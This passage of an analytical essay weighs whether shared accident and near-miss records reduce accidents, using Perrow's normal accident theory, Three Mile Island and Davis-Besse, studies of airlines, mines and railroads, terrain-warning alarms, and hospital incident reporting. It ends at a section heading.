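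Engineers would have far fewer than 166 million triples to check if most parts cannot affect each other, but they could check only the connections they knew about. Perrow himself says that planned and visible interactions predominate even in the most complex systems. If each of the 1,000 parts can affect only five others, there are 2,500 pairs and at most 10,000 connected triples, which a team of engineers could work through. But the tanker's oil reached the engine room because of where the gash was, and a diagram of the ship's fuel and cargo systems would probably not have included that route.

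A better reply is that accidents can have something in common even when their sequences differ. Peter Ladkin, who classifies the causes of aviation accidents, cites a motto among investigators that every accident is different, but answers that people can learn from accidents only by finding similarities. He considers a class of causes useful when the same precaution works against everything in it. On the tanker, somebody had tied a fire door open, and a fleeing crew member did not close it, so the fire spread. Keeping fire doors closed would slow a fire on any ship, whether it began with a wreck or a cigarette, so the crew would not have to foresee the combination of events that caused it.

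The arithmetic supports this reply too. Each part belongs to 498,501 triples, so replacing one unreliable valve makes all of those triples less likely to fail together. If engineers used failure records to halve the failure rate of every part, the chance of any three independent parts failing together would fall to an eighth, even if nobody had identified a dangerous combination. Engineers can therefore make accidents rarer without making any part perfect, although, as Downer points out, they could build a near-perfect valve for ten million dollars but could not treat every component that way.

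Perrow accepts that quality control, training and design experience reduce the frequency of system accidents, but writes that they "will not be sufficient". Whether a reduction to an eighth is sufficient depends on how much harm one accident could do. It might satisfy the owners of a paper mill, but Perrow would not accept it for a plant that could contaminate a whole region. In *The Next Catastrophe* (2007) he looked for ways to limit the harm from accidents whatever their cause. *Errors in organizations*, a commentary on his work, gives the example of keeping railway tankers of chlorine out of crowded cities, which can be done without any record of how tankers leak.

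### Safeguards that cause accidents

Learning from an accident usually means adding something, such as an alarm, a back-up or a procedure. Perrow thinks these additions cause a disproportionate share of later accidents, and he wants designers to include safety measures from the start. If he is right, this is a serious problem for anyone who learns from accident reports, because the reports come after the system is built.

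Several of Perrow's cases involve failures in testing or safety devices. A short circuit in a testing device drained the power of one of NASA's Ranger moon probes before it arrived. At Three Mile Island, he says, one of the four failures was in a newly installed safety device. He also cites E. W. Hagen, an editor of the journal *Nuclear Safety*, who complained that engineers always responded to failures caused by complexity by adding more components.

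Perrow's most instructive case is a false warning of nuclear attack at NORAD, the North American air defence command. NORAD's equipment continuously sent test messages to check its lines to the command posts. These messages had the same format as a real warning, with the number of missiles set to zero. A 46-cent computer chip failed and changed the zero to a two. NORAD could not find the cause, so it left the system as it was to see whether the alarm would return. Three days later it did, and bomber crews started their engines again.

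A test of the lines had caused the alarm, as Perrow's premise would suggest. The repair fits the premise less well, because NORAD changed the format of the test message so that it no longer resembled an attack, which removed a dangerous interaction without adding another. NORAD also installed monitors to show what its equipment was actually sending. Perrow notes that the operators at Three Mile Island had lacked a similar indicator for their relief valve. Although a warning system and a reactor share few parts, engineers in either place could have learned from the other to display what a device has done.

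Corrective steps can also fail to address an accident's cause. In 1994 two American fighters shot down two American helicopters carrying peacekeeping officials over northern Iraq. Scott Snook, who taught at the US military academy at West Point, traced the accident to small departures from written procedure. Each was practical on its own, but they had built up separately in different units over more than three years of safe flights. Perrow thinks the hundreds of remedies that followed were largely irrelevant.

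These cases show that safeguards can cause accidents, but not that they cause more than they prevent. Accident reports are certain to include an extra valve that causes an explosion, but may never mention one that prevents an explosion.

### Warnings that people did not use

Perrow bases his premise about losses on what he calls the "socialization of risk". He describes a large reinsurance company, which insures other insurers, that made more money by moving premiums between currencies than from insurance. It hired more traders, cut its staff of property inspectors, and encouraged the remaining inspectors to sign up riskier properties. More fires and explosions followed, but the currency gains more than covered the claims. Even with an excellent database of industrial fires, the company would have had little reason to use it.

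The same separation can distort the records. Perrow reports that American petrochemical companies hired contractors for much of their most dangerous maintenance, and that the industry's safety statistics left out the contractors' deaths. A company's record would therefore improve when it contracted out its riskiest jobs, even if as many people died doing them as before.

Production pressure can lead people to take risks they know about. In 1967 the captain of the *Torrey Canyon*, a large tanker bound for Wales, chose a route through the Scilly Islands, where 257 ships had been wrecked between 1679 and 1933. It would save about six hours, and the company's agent had told him that if he missed the tide he would have to wait five days. He met fishing boats, turned late, and ran onto rocks with 100,000 tons of oil. (The standard sailing directions called the passage "perfectly simple" for a ship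 that checked its position often, so his choice was less reckless than the number of wrecks suggests.)

An even clearer case is the Union Carbide plant in West Virginia that leaked toxic gas less than a year after methyl isocyanate killed thousands at Bhopal. Perrow (2011) reports that the company promised to store only the small amounts of methyl isocyanate it needed for production, but soon went back to storing it in bulk. In 2008, when Bayer owned the plant, an explosion killed two workers and threatened to release 4,000 gallons of the chemical. Everyone in the industry knew how dangerous methyl isocyanate was, so a better database could hardly have helped.

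Regulators may respond to warnings and then come under pressure to stop. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission sharply increased its inspections after some embarrassing near misses. Perrow writes that Senator Pete Domenici, who had received large donations from the nuclear industry, then threatened to halve the Commission's budget, and the agency cut the inspections back.

Perrow chose these cases to illustrate failure, so they don't show how often a firm or regulator reads a warning and acts on it. Governments can also change the incentives these cases describe. Perrow wants the owners of risky systems to pay the full cost of their accidents, and an owner who had to do so would have more use for a database.

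If most disasters are preventable, as Perrow thinks, his argument from incentives matters more than his argument from combinations. In *Getting to Catastrophe* (2012), he adds Fukushima to the well-known disasters that were not normal accidents. Fukushima's owner had admitted that it knew of the danger from earthquakes and tsunamis and chose to ignore it. Andrew Hopkins, in *The limits of normal accident theory*, objects that the theory applies to only a very small category of accidents. Perrow's claim that sharing cannot help therefore covers only a few accidents. For the rest, he has shown only that people often do not act on what they know.

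### Three Mile Island and Davis-Besse

Three Mile Island should be the best case for the premise about combinations, since Perrow built his theory on it. Downer writes that the exact combination of failures might never recur even if the plant ran unaltered for ten thousand years. His account includes a blocked filter that tripped the valves feeding the cooling system, back-up valves that were closed, and a tag that hid the light showing they were closed.

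The most dangerous part of the accident had already happened eighteen months earlier at Davis-Besse, an Ohio nuclear plant with a reactor from the same manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox. On 24 September 1977, a relief valve there stuck open. Pressure in the reactor fell, but the reading that operators used to judge the water level rose, and they cut back the emergency water. The core survived because the plant was running at only 9% of full power and the operators closed off the valve after about 20 minutes.

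The presidential commission on Three Mile Island, chaired by John Kemeny, found that the manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had both investigated the event at Davis-Besse, but neither had told other plants how their operators should respond. More than a year before Three Mile Island, a Babcock & Wilcox engineer had warned colleagues in a memo that the same event at full power might well uncover the core and damage the fuel.

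This is awkward for Perrow, who writes in his encyclopedia entry that the designers at Three Mile Island had not conceived that pockets of steam could produce misleading readings. That may have been true when they designed the reactor, but by early 1978 some of the manufacturer's engineers knew that operators could misread a rising water level and shut off water that the core needed. The full combination of failures at Three Mile Island was new, but the manufacturer and the regulator both had a record on file of the one that did most of the damage.

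A one-sentence warning not to cut back the emergency water based on the level reading alone might have saved the core, though nobody can test this. Operators who followed it would probably have kept the core covered, even without understanding what was wrong or knowing about the closed back-up valves. But the warning would have had to reach the night shift, and the crew would have had to trust it over their earlier training while dozens of alarms sounded.

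Davis-Besse therefore counts against the claim that no record could have helped at Three Mile Island, but it does not show that sharing works, because nobody shared the warning. A defender of Perrow could still say that two capable organisations had the warning for over a year without passing it on, and that organisations normally behave this way. Perrow's argument would then rest on the behaviour of the people who run reactors rather than on the complexity of the reactors.

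### Sagan's obstacles to learning

Scott Sagan developed this side of the argument in his nuclear weapons study, *The Limits of Safety* (1993). He used Perrow's theory to derive three main obstacles to learning: people deny responsibility, staff report events inaccurately, and organisations reconstruct their own history. At a fuel depot, a supervisor might report a faulty gauge but leave out that she was away from her screen. Her manager, who had refused to pay for a new gauge, might decide that she needs retraining. A year later, the firm's official account might credit the retraining with solving the problem. If the firm sent that account to a database, other depots would retrain their supervisors instead of replacing faulty gauges.

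Perrow thought Sagan had improved his theory by investigating the influence of group interests instead of simply assuming it. Sagan found that these interests could prevent learning and could also produce harmful lessons. Sagan also drew on the "garbage can" model of organisations, in which goals are unclear, staff come and go, and problems meet solutions almost at random. A good report may fail in such an organisation simply because it arrives when nobody is looking for the solution it proposes.

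High reliability researchers count learning from accidents and near misses among the habits of safe organisations. In a passage reproduced in *High reliability organizations*, Sagan acknowledges that they think a well-designed organisation can compensate for human weaknesses, without believing that people are perfectly rational. ASRS is designed to do this. It protects pilots from punishment, so they have less reason to leave things out, and its analysts work outside the airline, so they have less interest in defending the airline's history. But ASRS does little about an official who receives an alert and denies that the problem is his.

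The obstacles Sagan found may also be weaker in open industries. He studied military organisations that kept many of their accidents secret, and Perrow considers secret organisations especially vulnerable and the least likely to adopt his reforms. An airline would find it harder to rewrite the history of a crash, because the crash is reported in the news and investigators, unions and passengers' lawyers all want to know the cause.

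### Accidents that nobody could foresee but everyone can learn from

Downer adds a kind of accident that Perrow's theory leaves out. On 28 April 1988, an Aloha Airlines Boeing 737 was at 24,000 feet over Hawaii when about 18 feet of the cabin's outer skin tore away. A flight attendant was swept out and died, but the pilots landed the plane. Boeing had designed the aircraft to survive a tear. Straps divided the metal skin into panels ten inches square, so that a crack would turn when it reached a strap and open only a small flap. The aircraft's body could tolerate a crack 40 inches long, and engineers believed that no crack could grow from invisible to that length between inspections.

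They were wrong, because tiny cracks around neighbouring rivets could join almost at once into a single crack longer than 40 inches. Downer calls this an "epistemic accident", one caused by a logical, well-founded engineering belief that turns out to be false. Such accidents are more likely in highly innovative systems, where engineers have had less time to discover which of their beliefs are wrong.

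Like a normal accident, an epistemic accident is unforeseeable. But it is likely to recur, because every aircraft of that design was built on the same false belief. It also teaches engineers something they did not know. A shared record is therefore more useful for epistemic accidents than for normal ones.

| Kind of accident | Why it happens | Will it recur? | What a shared record can do |
|---|---|---|---|
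| Normal | Ordinary small failures combine | Probably not in the same form | Help engineers make each small failure rarer |
| Epistemic | A well-founded belief is false | Yes, until engineers correct the belief | Warn everyone who relies on the belief, after the first event |
| Preventable | Someone misses or ignores a known danger | Yes | Supply the warning, if anyone will act on it |

Some accidents are hard to classify. Investigators criticised Aloha's maintenance, and the industry already knew that the skins of some early 737s had flaws that led to cracks, so a critic could call the accident preventable. Downer replies that nobody expected those cracks to overcome the straps. He also has to reclassify some of Perrow's cases. Perrow's book includes repeated accidents caused by a flawed cargo door latch on the DC-10 airliner, but Downer says they were never normal accidents in the strict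 sense. If repeated accidents don't count as normal, the claim that normal accidents do not recur is partly true by definition.

Three Mile Island seems to belong in two rows of the table. Its small failures combined as Perrow describes, but the operators had also learned to trust a water-level reading that could rise while the reactor was losing water. An earlier incident at Davis-Besse, which happened at low power and hurt nobody, had shown that this trust was misplaced, but operators at other plants with the same kind of reactor were still trained to rely on the reading.

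## Have industries that learn from accidents had fewer of them?

The unused warning from Davis-Besse shows that organisations can fail to learn, but a single case can't show how often they succeed. To find that out, researchers have to count accidents at many firms over many years. Accidents have become much rarer in several industries, but it is harder to show that learning caused the decline, and harder still to attribute it to a database.

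### How many accidents does it take to see an improvement?

Suppose an industry with two serious accidents a year starts sharing its accident reports, and the accident rate halves. A researcher compares the years before the change with an equal number of years after it. Each accident is twice as likely to fall in the first period as in the second, whereas it would be equally likely to fall in either if sharing had made no difference. Detecting the effect is like telling a fair coin from one that lands heads two times in three.

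For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, the number of accidents needed is about

n = (1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(p(1 − p)))² ÷ (0.5 − p)²

where *p* is the share of accidents that fall in the second period. With *p* at one third, *n* is about 68, the same number as in the imagined trial at chemical plants. If nothing had changed, we would expect 34 of these 68 accidents in the second period, with a standard deviation of about 4, so the researcher would report an improvement only if there were fewer than about 26. If the rate really halved, the second period would have about 23 on average, and fewer than 26 about 80% of the time.

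The researcher needs about 46 accidents before the change and 23 after it. At two accidents a year before the change, that means 23 years of data on each side. If sharing cut accidents by only a fifth, the researcher would need about 350 accidents before and 280 after, or roughly 176 years on each side.

Counting near misses or pooling data from many firms shortens the wait, but a second problem remains because other things also change over such long periods. An industry that starts sharing reports may also buy new equipment and face stricter inspectors.

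### How learning studies work

Most studies of learning from accidents borrow a model from manufacturing, where the cost of making something tends to fall as a factory makes more of it. For accidents, the model is

accident rate = *a* × experience^(−*b*)

where *a* is the starting rate and *b* measures how fast the organisation learns. If *b* is 0.2, each doubling of experience multiplies the rate by 2^(−0.2), or 0.87, which is a cut of about 13%. Halving the rate takes five doublings, or 32 times the experience. Progress slows down because each doubling takes longer than the last. An airline that has flown a million flights, and flies a million more each year, doubles its experience in one year, but the next doubling takes two years and the one after that takes four.

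To study learning from failure, researchers split experience into parts, such as a firm's own accidents, its accident-free operations and other firms' accidents. If a firm's accident rate falls after its own accidents, they infer that it learned from them, and they infer vicarious learning if the rate falls after accidents at other firms. But total experience always increases over time, as do many other things that make an industry safer, so a falling accident rate could be due to better technology rather than learning.

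*The Empirics of Learning from Failure* (Bennett and Snyder, 2017) shows that a common type of analysis can appear to show learning where there is none. The analysis predicts each outcome from the running totals of past successes and past failures. Bennett and Snyder applied it to 1,000 simulated attempts at a task, each with the same 1% chance of failure. The results suggested that past failures made later ones less likely, and over many simulations the results were statistically significant far more often than the 5% expected by chance.

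Part of the reason is that the success total rises between one failure and the next while the failure total stays the same, and each of these stretches ends with a failure by definition. Failure therefore appears to become more likely as successes accumulate, and less likely once the failure total goes up by one. When Bennett and Snyder ran this analysis on American liver transplants, they found that transplant centres appeared to learn from patients' deaths, but the apparent effect was only about half as large as in randomly generated data. When they looked only at recent operations, they found no direct evidence of learning.

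They say three of the studies below, on airlines, railroads and space launches, use similar models. They did not rerun those studies, and they accept that some of the results may be unaffected because the methods differ.

### Learning from one's own accidents

Haunschild and Sullivan (2002), in *Learning from Complexity*, used official reports on accidents and incidents at US airlines from 1983 to 1997. They counted each airline's events over the previous three years and gave older events less weight, which avoids some of the problems with cumulative totals that can only rise. On average, an airline had about four accidents and incidents per 100,000 departures. Each additional recent event was associated with a rate 0.04 lower, or about 1%.

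The variety of causes seemed to matter more. Haunschild and Sullivan sorted causes into 23 categories and measured variety as −Σ *p* ln *p*, where *p* is each category's share of the causes. An airline whose accidents all have the same cause scores 0, and one with four equally common causes scores 1.39. An increase in variety of one standard deviation, a typical difference between airlines, was associated with 1.66 fewer events per 100,000 departures, about 40% of the average rate.

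An airline executive gave an example of how this might work. His airline had two accidents within a year. In one, a pilot took off without de-icing the plane. In the other, maintenance workers forgot to replace covers on the engines, which lost their oil in flight. The accidents looked unrelated until the airline saw that they had in common a culture that pushed everyone to depart on time. If both had involved ice, the airline might have written a stricter de-icing rule and looked no further.

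Airlines with more events also had more varied causes, and the two measures correlate at 0.82, so it is hard to say whether an airline learned from the variety or just from the number. Haunschild and Sullivan also tested directly for recurrence, by checking whether an airline that had several accidents with one type of cause went on to have fewer of that type. They found this effect only for accidents with a single cause, not for the whole sample, which counts against the expectation that a record of past causes will stop those causes from returning.

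The estimate for coal mines is much larger. *These Lives Will Not Be Lost in Vain* (Madsen, 2009) covers 20,864 US coal mines and 938 fatal accidents between 1983 and 2006. According to BYU, Madsen's university, a fatal accident made another one at the same mine about 85% less likely over the next two years. The benefit then faded and was gone by about five years after the accident. A minor accident made a fatal one 7% less likely for a year.

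The 85% figure may be based on very few repeat accidents. The average mine has a fatal accident once in 250 years. If all mines were equally dangerous, we would expect only seven or eight of the 938 accidents to be followed by another at the same mine within two years, even without any learning. Large and dangerous mines will have had more repeats than this, but probably still not many. A mine may also stand idle after a death, and the lower risk during that time could be mistaken for learning unless the analysis adjusted for hours worked.

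The fading is easier to explain. Madsen points out that 37% of the industry's workers leave their employer each year. If everyone at a mine is equally likely to leave, only about 10% of those who were there when an accident happened will still be there five years later. A written record could remain after they leave, but it would help only if the new workers or their managers used it.

Haunschild, Polidoro and Chandler (2015), in *Organizational Oscillation Between Learning and Forgetting*, propose that firms forget because safety competes with other goals. They developed the idea from the losses of the space shuttles *Challenger* and *Columbia* and tested it on pharmaceutical firms that introduced new drugs in the United States from 1997 to 2004. One of the researchers writes in Avnet's *Never Again…* that a third of the 146 firms had a serious drug error in those years. Afterwards these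 firms tested their drugs more and applied for fewer patents. As the effect of the error wore off, they returned to other goals and new errors followed. This is evidence that a serious error changes a firm's behavior, at least for a time, but the study covers firms' own errors, so it can't show whether a warning from another firm would have the same effect.

In *Failing to learn?*, Madsen and Desai (2010) studied the world's orbital rocket launches from 1957 to 2004. They concluded that organisations learn more from failed launches than from successful ones, and that they forget the lessons of failure more slowly. Bennett and Snyder's criticism applies most directly to this study, because it predicts each launch's outcome from the running totals of successes and failures. The result may still be right, because engineers have strong reasons to find out why a rocket exploded and few reasons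 to examine one that reached orbit. But a launch programme that keeps failing may also lose its funding, so those with long records will tend to be the ones that fixed their rockets.

### Learning from other people's accidents

The case for a shared database depends on vicarious learning, which can fail even between two firms with the same equipment. British Airways and Air France were the only airlines that flew Concorde, a supersonic airliner. Haunschild and Sullivan report that British Airways had recommended changes to the aircraft's water deflector in 1995. When an Air France Concorde crashed in 2000, investigators found that the French airline had not made them. (This doesn't mean that the deflector caused the crash.)

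Madsen estimated that a fatal accident at one mine made another 2.5% to 3% less likely at any other US mine. This is a much smaller reduction than at the mine that had the accident, but it applies to far more mines. The sample had about 39 fatal accidents a year, so a 2.5% cut would prevent about one a year. At the mine itself, where the yearly chance of a fatal accident might be one in 250, an 85% cut would prevent about 0.003 a year. Even if that mine were ten times as dangerous as the average, the benefit elsewhere would be about 30 times as large. A database that helps each reader only slightly could therefore save more lives than a thorough response at the accident site.

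The estimate for other mines is also the least reliable. A national change that happened to follow an accident could affect every mine at once and look like vicarious learning. BYU reports that the effect on other mines grew stronger after three or four years, probably because of tighter regulation. If so, mine owners may have been obeying new rules rather than learning from one another.

Haunschild and Sullivan found that airlines with many types of aircraft had lower accident rates as the whole industry gained experience, while airlines with few types did not. But they measured industry experience by the total distance that all airlines had flown, which rises every year, as do the quality of aircraft and the number of rules. They accept that their measure could reflect better aircraft or more rules. They suggest that airlines with more types of aircraft may have had safety departments to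 study other airlines' accidents, or may have been under more pressure from regulators.

Dahlin and Baum (2007), in *Aspiration performance and railroads' patterns of learning from train wrecks and crashes*, analysed the accident costs of the largest American freight railroads from 1975 to 2001. A railroad benefited more from its own experience when its accident rate was close to the level it aimed for, and more from other railroads' experience when its rate was well above or below that level. A company that is satisfied with its safety may therefore have the least interest in a shared database, even if the database describes an accident it is about to repeat.

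Dahlin and Baum (2025), in *My Accident or Yours?*, returned to the same industry and period to study how railroads learn from accidents. They distinguish four ways: a railroad can analyse its own accident, copy what another railroad did after an accident, adopt an outside agency's recommendations, or follow rules that a regulator made after studying accidents across the industry. They conclude that railroads learned more from others' accidents than from their own, and that they learned from others through recommendations and regulation. Railroads also learned more from an agency's recommendations than from its analyses.

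This is the best support among these studies for keeping shared accident records, and Dahlin and Baum call such outside stores of experience "key enablers" of learning. But it supports only systems in which an agency turns reports into specific instructions and a regulator can make those instructions compulsory. The other studies use accident records as data, but they infer learning from later accidents or from changes in what firms do, so they can't show whether anyone at an airline or a mine ever looked up someone else's accident.

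A safety recommendation can also remain optional for decades. A fatal derailment of an Amtrak passenger train in Montana happened on track owned by the freight railroad BNSF. According to Murphy, Parsley and colleagues (2025), the NTSB found that the rail-wear limits it had recommended in the 1980s would have required BNSF to replace that rail. In July 2023, the NTSB again asked the Federal Railroad Administration to regulate rail wear. The agency said it would consider the recommendation, but as of December 2025 the NTSB's website showed no further response.

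### A direct test of near-miss reporting

The railroads have also tested a reporting system on its own, the Confidential Close Call Reporting System (C3RS). Employees report near misses without fear of discipline, and NASA removes their names, much as it does for pilots. A team of workers, managers and government officials then studies the reports and proposes changes at the railroad. C3RS covers more of the learning loop than a database alone, because the people who analyse the reports are close to the people who can act on them.

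*Confidential Close Call Reporting System (C3RS) Lessons Learned Evaluation* (Ranney, Davey and colleagues, 2019) followed four pilot sites over 12 years. Derailments fell at three of them. At one site, derailments due to human factors fell by 41%. At another, derailments were 30% lower and injuries 18% lower in periods when employees used the system heavily. Derailments, including minor ones, are much more common than airliner crashes, so researchers can look for an effect at a single site.

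These results are encouraging, but the railroads were not chosen at random, and a railroad that volunteers for such a pilot may have managers who are already trying to improve safety in other ways. The comparison of heavy and light use has a similar weakness, since a manager who encourages reporting may also pay for more training. Four sites are too few to separate these explanations. A stronger test would start the system at different sites in a random order and compare sites that have it with those still waiting.

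Later evaluations give some idea of what railroads do with the reports. In *Evaluating Processes, Outcomes, and Sustainability for FRA's Confidential Close Call Reporting System*, Multer, Safar and colleagues (2024) classified the corrective actions of participating railroads. They found that 15.5% were engineering changes, 43.5% were administrative or organisational, 27.2% were symbolic and 13.8% aimed at behaviour. Symbolic measures, such as warning signs, work only if people notice and follow them. Safety engineers generally believe that engineering changes are the most durable. If they are right, most of the railroads' remedies were of the weaker kinds. The Federal Railroad Administration's (2026) evaluation of a newer pilot at a large railroad aimed to document how the company introduced the system and how to strengthen it, so it adds advice for other railroads but no new test of whether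 the system improves safety.

### Did reporting make flying safer?

Aviation is the standard example of an industry that learned from its accidents, and its record has improved enormously. Haunschild and Sullivan reproduce accident rates for the large US airlines. These are some of them, in accidents per million departures:

| Airline | 1957–60 | 1971–75 | 1981–86 |
|---|---|---|---|
| American | 24.8 | 9.1 | 3.8 |
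| Delta | 10.9 | 11.6 | 1.6 |
| Northwest | 33.2 | 12.2 | 1.8 |
| Pan Am | 40.3 | 17.2 | 6.1 |
| TWA | 19.4 | 15.4 | 1.6 |
| United | 11.5 | 4.6 | 4.5 |

The International Civil Aviation Organization, a United Nations agency, counted 95 accidents in about 37 million scheduled departures worldwide in 2024, or 2.56 per million, up from 1.87 in 2023. Most of these accidents killed nobody. US passenger airlines went from February 2009 to January 2025 without a crash that killed more than one person. Then a regional jet and an army helicopter collided near Washington, killing 67 people. That one collision is too little evidence to show whether flying has become more dangerous.

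ASRS began only in 1976, so it can't explain the early part of this improvement. Haunschild and Sullivan's figures include rates for eleven airlines in all three of the periods 1957–60, 1971–75 and 1981–86. For the median airline, the rate fell by 60% between the first and second periods and by 58% between the second and third. The second fall took less time, so improvement may have sped up slightly. But several other things also changed in those years, and the rates of individual airlines vary too much to support a firm conclusion.

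Jet engines better explain the early decline. Airlines replaced most of their piston-engined aircraft with jets in the late 1950s and the 1960s, and jet engines fail less often. Later, autopilots and computerised instruments took over tasks in which pilots made mistakes, though they also confused pilots in new ways. Simulators let crews practise emergencies too dangerous to rehearse in the air.

However, some of these rival explanations are results of learning from failure. Engine makers improve their engines partly by studying the ones that break. Training improved in the same way. In 1978 a United airliner ran out of fuel near Portland, Oregon, while its captain was dealing with a landing-gear problem and did not respond adequately to his crew's concerns about fuel. The NTSB recommended training captains to listen and other crew members to speak up, and airlines later developed courses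 to teach this. A statistical model that treats "training" and "learning from accidents" as competing explanations would attribute any improvement to the courses and none to the investigation.

The effects of regulation and independent investigation are also hard to separate, because investigators can explain a crash but need a regulator to turn their findings into requirements for every airline. Voluntary reports add information about hazards that have not yet caused a crash. Perrow himself suggested, in work that Haunschild and Sullivan cite, that airlines might have relatively few serious accidents partly because information about errors spreads efficiently.

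Access to information can't be the whole explanation, because US airlines had very unequal safety records even though all of them could read the same NTSB reports and use the same confidential reporting system. In Haunschild and Sullivan's sample, airlines with few aircraft types had 7.42 accidents and incidents per 100,000 departures, against 2.82 for those with many. This doesn't prove that the first group ignored the records, since many of them were small and may have flown smaller aircraft from less well-equipped airports.

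### A warning that every airliner had to carry

The effect of learning is easier to follow for one class of accident and one remedy. In a "controlled flight into terrain", a crew flies a working aircraft into the ground or water without realising the danger until it is too late. TWA Flight 514, the crash near Dulles, was one of several such accidents to US airliners in the early 1970s. Studies of these accidents concluded that many crews could have saved themselves if a device had warned them in time, and the NTSB recommended such a device.

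On 18 December 1974, 17 days after Flight 514 crashed, the FAA published a rule requiring large airliners to carry a ground-proximity warning system. The FAA could act this quickly because it was also responding to earlier crashes. The system measures the aircraft's height with a radio altimeter, which bounces a signal off the ground. If the ground is getting closer too fast, or the aircraft is too low for that stage of its flight, it sounds an alarm so the crew can pull up.

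The alarm sounds when an aircraft is too low, whatever the reason. The captain of Flight 514 had misunderstood his clearance, while crews in other accidents misread an altimeter or were busy with a faulty light. A database search for unclear clearances would have found only some of these accidents. The alarm also keeps working after the people who remember the crashes have retired.

Controlled flight into terrain became much rarer among large US airliners after the rule. This is stronger evidence than the overall decline in accidents, because reliable engines do little to stop a crew from flying into a mountain. But the device was not the only cause. After the crash of Flight 514, the FAA also clarified its approach procedures, and in the later 1970s it gave controllers a computer system that alerted them when an aircraft was too low.

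Later accidents also showed that the first devices gave little warning of a steep mountain ahead, because a radio altimeter measures only the height above the ground directly below. In December 1995 an American Airlines crew near Cali, Colombia, turned towards the wrong radio beacon and flew into a mountainous area at night. The alarm sounded about 12 seconds before impact. The pilots applied full power and pulled up, but they did not retract the speed brakes, the wing panels they had raised to slow the aircraft. The crash killed 159 people.

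Engineers were already developing an improved system that compares the aircraft's position with a stored map of the terrain and can warn pilots roughly a minute ahead. In 2000, the FAA issued a rule requiring the system and gave airlines until 2005 to install it on existing aircraft.

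## Why has incident reporting shown so little effect in health care?

A regulator required the terrain alarm on every large airliner, but hospitals copied a different part of aviation's approach, the collection of reports. In 1999 the US Institute of Medicine's *To Err Is Human* brought medical error to wide public attention. *How effective are incident reporting systems for improving patient safety?* (Stavropoulou, Doherty and Tosey, 2015) describes how reporting systems then spread to hospitals. People credited these systems with making air travel much safer and assumed that hospitals would benefit too. England's National Reporting and Learning System (NRLS) began in 2003 and Ireland's system in 2004, and every public hospital in Australia had to have one by January 2005. Health care is therefore the closest thing to a test of whether incident reporting works outside aviation.

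Staff in England reported 612,414 incidents to the National Reporting and Learning System (NRLS) in the six months to March 2012. That is about ten times as many a month as NASA's aviation system, on which the NRLS was modelled, receives today. In health care, "incident" covers harm as well as near misses, and about 1% of these reports involved severe harm or death. Stavropoulou and colleagues cite an estimate that the system's cost was equivalent to 1,184 health service employees doing nothing but filling in forms. NHS England has since replaced the NRLS with Learn from Patient Safety Events.

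### What the reviews found

Stavropoulou and colleagues found 43 studies of hospital reporting systems. Eight of them compared reporting with other ways of finding errors, and they gave no strong evidence that reporting finds errors better. In an Australian intensive care unit, staff reported equipment faults and near misses that did not appear in patients' medical records, but the records contained infections and unrelieved pain that nobody had reported. In an English hospital, staff had reported none of the unplanned transfers to intensive care or unplanned returns to the operating theatre found in the records.

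The other 35 studies looked at what hospitals did with the reports. Stavropoulou and colleagues classified the evidence in 33 of them as single-loop learning, such as a new label or a revised guideline. Ten studies also claimed changes that might amount to double-loop learning, mostly a better safety culture, but none had enough evidence to support the claim.

Few of the studies measured whether patients came to less harm. Twelve described training that hospitals gave in response to reports, but only one showed that errors fell as a result. All four studies of new technology, however, reported success. In the radiation department at Johns Hopkins in Baltimore, for example, physicists hid the treatment fields not in use for a patient so staff could not select one by mistake. Nobody reported an out-of-sequence treatment after that.

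Some apparent successes are hard to interpret because hospitals measured them with the same incident reports they used to plan the changes. A secure psychiatric hospital in Wales used its reports to find out when violence and self-harm were most common, and changed its staffing to match. Reported events then fell significantly over two years. Violence is hard to overlook, so this fall is more convincing than a fall in reported prescribing errors would be, but staff may have become used to minor violence and stopped reporting it.

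A later review came from the University of Basel in Switzerland. Goekcimen, Schwendimann and colleagues, in *Addressing Patient Safety Hazards Using Critical Incident Reporting in Hospitals* (2022), covered 41 studies with 479,483 reports from 212 hospitals. Only 15 of the studies described anything the hospitals had done to prevent further incidents. Thirteen of these gave a total of 118 examples, which the reviewers sorted by how much each one relied on human memory:

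| Strength of the action | Share of examples | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | 27% | Barcodes for checking medication |
| Intermediate | 42% | Cards listing emergency drugs |
| Weak | 31% | Extra training |

None of the 41 studies systematically reported whether the changes lasted. The other hospitals may have made changes that researchers left out because they were more interested in the reports. A Finnish study that Goekcimen and colleagues cite offers more direct evidence. Only 2.7% of its 16,019 reports led to a written recommendation for preventing a repeat. Many of the rest may not have needed one, but people still spent time writing and reading them.

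In studies that recorded who reported incidents, nurses sent 84% of the reports and doctors about 5%. A hospital that relies on its database may therefore know a lot about falls and missed doses but very little about wrong diagnoses.

Two other reviews examined how to get staff to report more. Cochrane's *Are interventions to improve clinical incidence reporting effective?* summarises a 2012 review that found only four suitable studies, none of them randomised. Reporting rose significantly in two. Health Quality Ontario's *Patient Safety Learning Systems* (2017) lists reasons why health workers don't report, including fear of blame, a lack of feedback, and the belief that reporting does not improve safety. That belief is reasonable for a nurse who has sent in ten reports and never had an answer, and it will make the nurse less likely to report the next problem. Neither review can show whether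 reporting makes patients safer, because the Cochrane reviewers counted reports and the Ontario reviewers excluded studies of effectiveness.

### No evidence of an effect, or evidence of no effect?

Stavropoulou and colleagues point out that a lack of evidence for deeper learning does not show that reporting is ineffective. A lack of evidence that reporting reduces patient harm does not show this either, because small studies would usually miss a modest benefit.

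Suppose a hospital admits 30,000 patients a year and one in 1,000 suffers a serious drug error, for a total of 30 errors a year. A new reporting system prevents a tenth of them, which leaves 27. But a yearly count of about 30 varies by chance, with a standard deviation of about 5.5. A researcher who compared the year before the change with the year after it would get a statistically significant result only about 7% of the time, and would otherwise report no significant effect even though the system prevented three serious errors a year.

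Only a study large enough to detect a worthwhile benefit could provide evidence that reporting has no effect. In this example, a study of about 50 such hospitals, each observed for a year before and a year after, would have an 80% chance of detecting the 10% reduction. It would also need comparison hospitals, in case something else had changed. Serious drug errors are common enough to make such a study feasible.

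A large benefit would be easier to detect. If the system halved errors, even the single hospital would have about a 60% chance of detecting the change in two years. Reporting systems have existed long enough that somebody should have noticed if effects of that size were common. However, few studies have counted harm, so the case against a large effect is weaker than one would expect from the number of published studies. It is hard to find a comparison group without a reporting system because most hospitals already have one. A health service could still test different responses to reports, for example by randomly choosing some hospitals to investigate fewer incidents more thoroughly.

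### Filing cabinets without investigators

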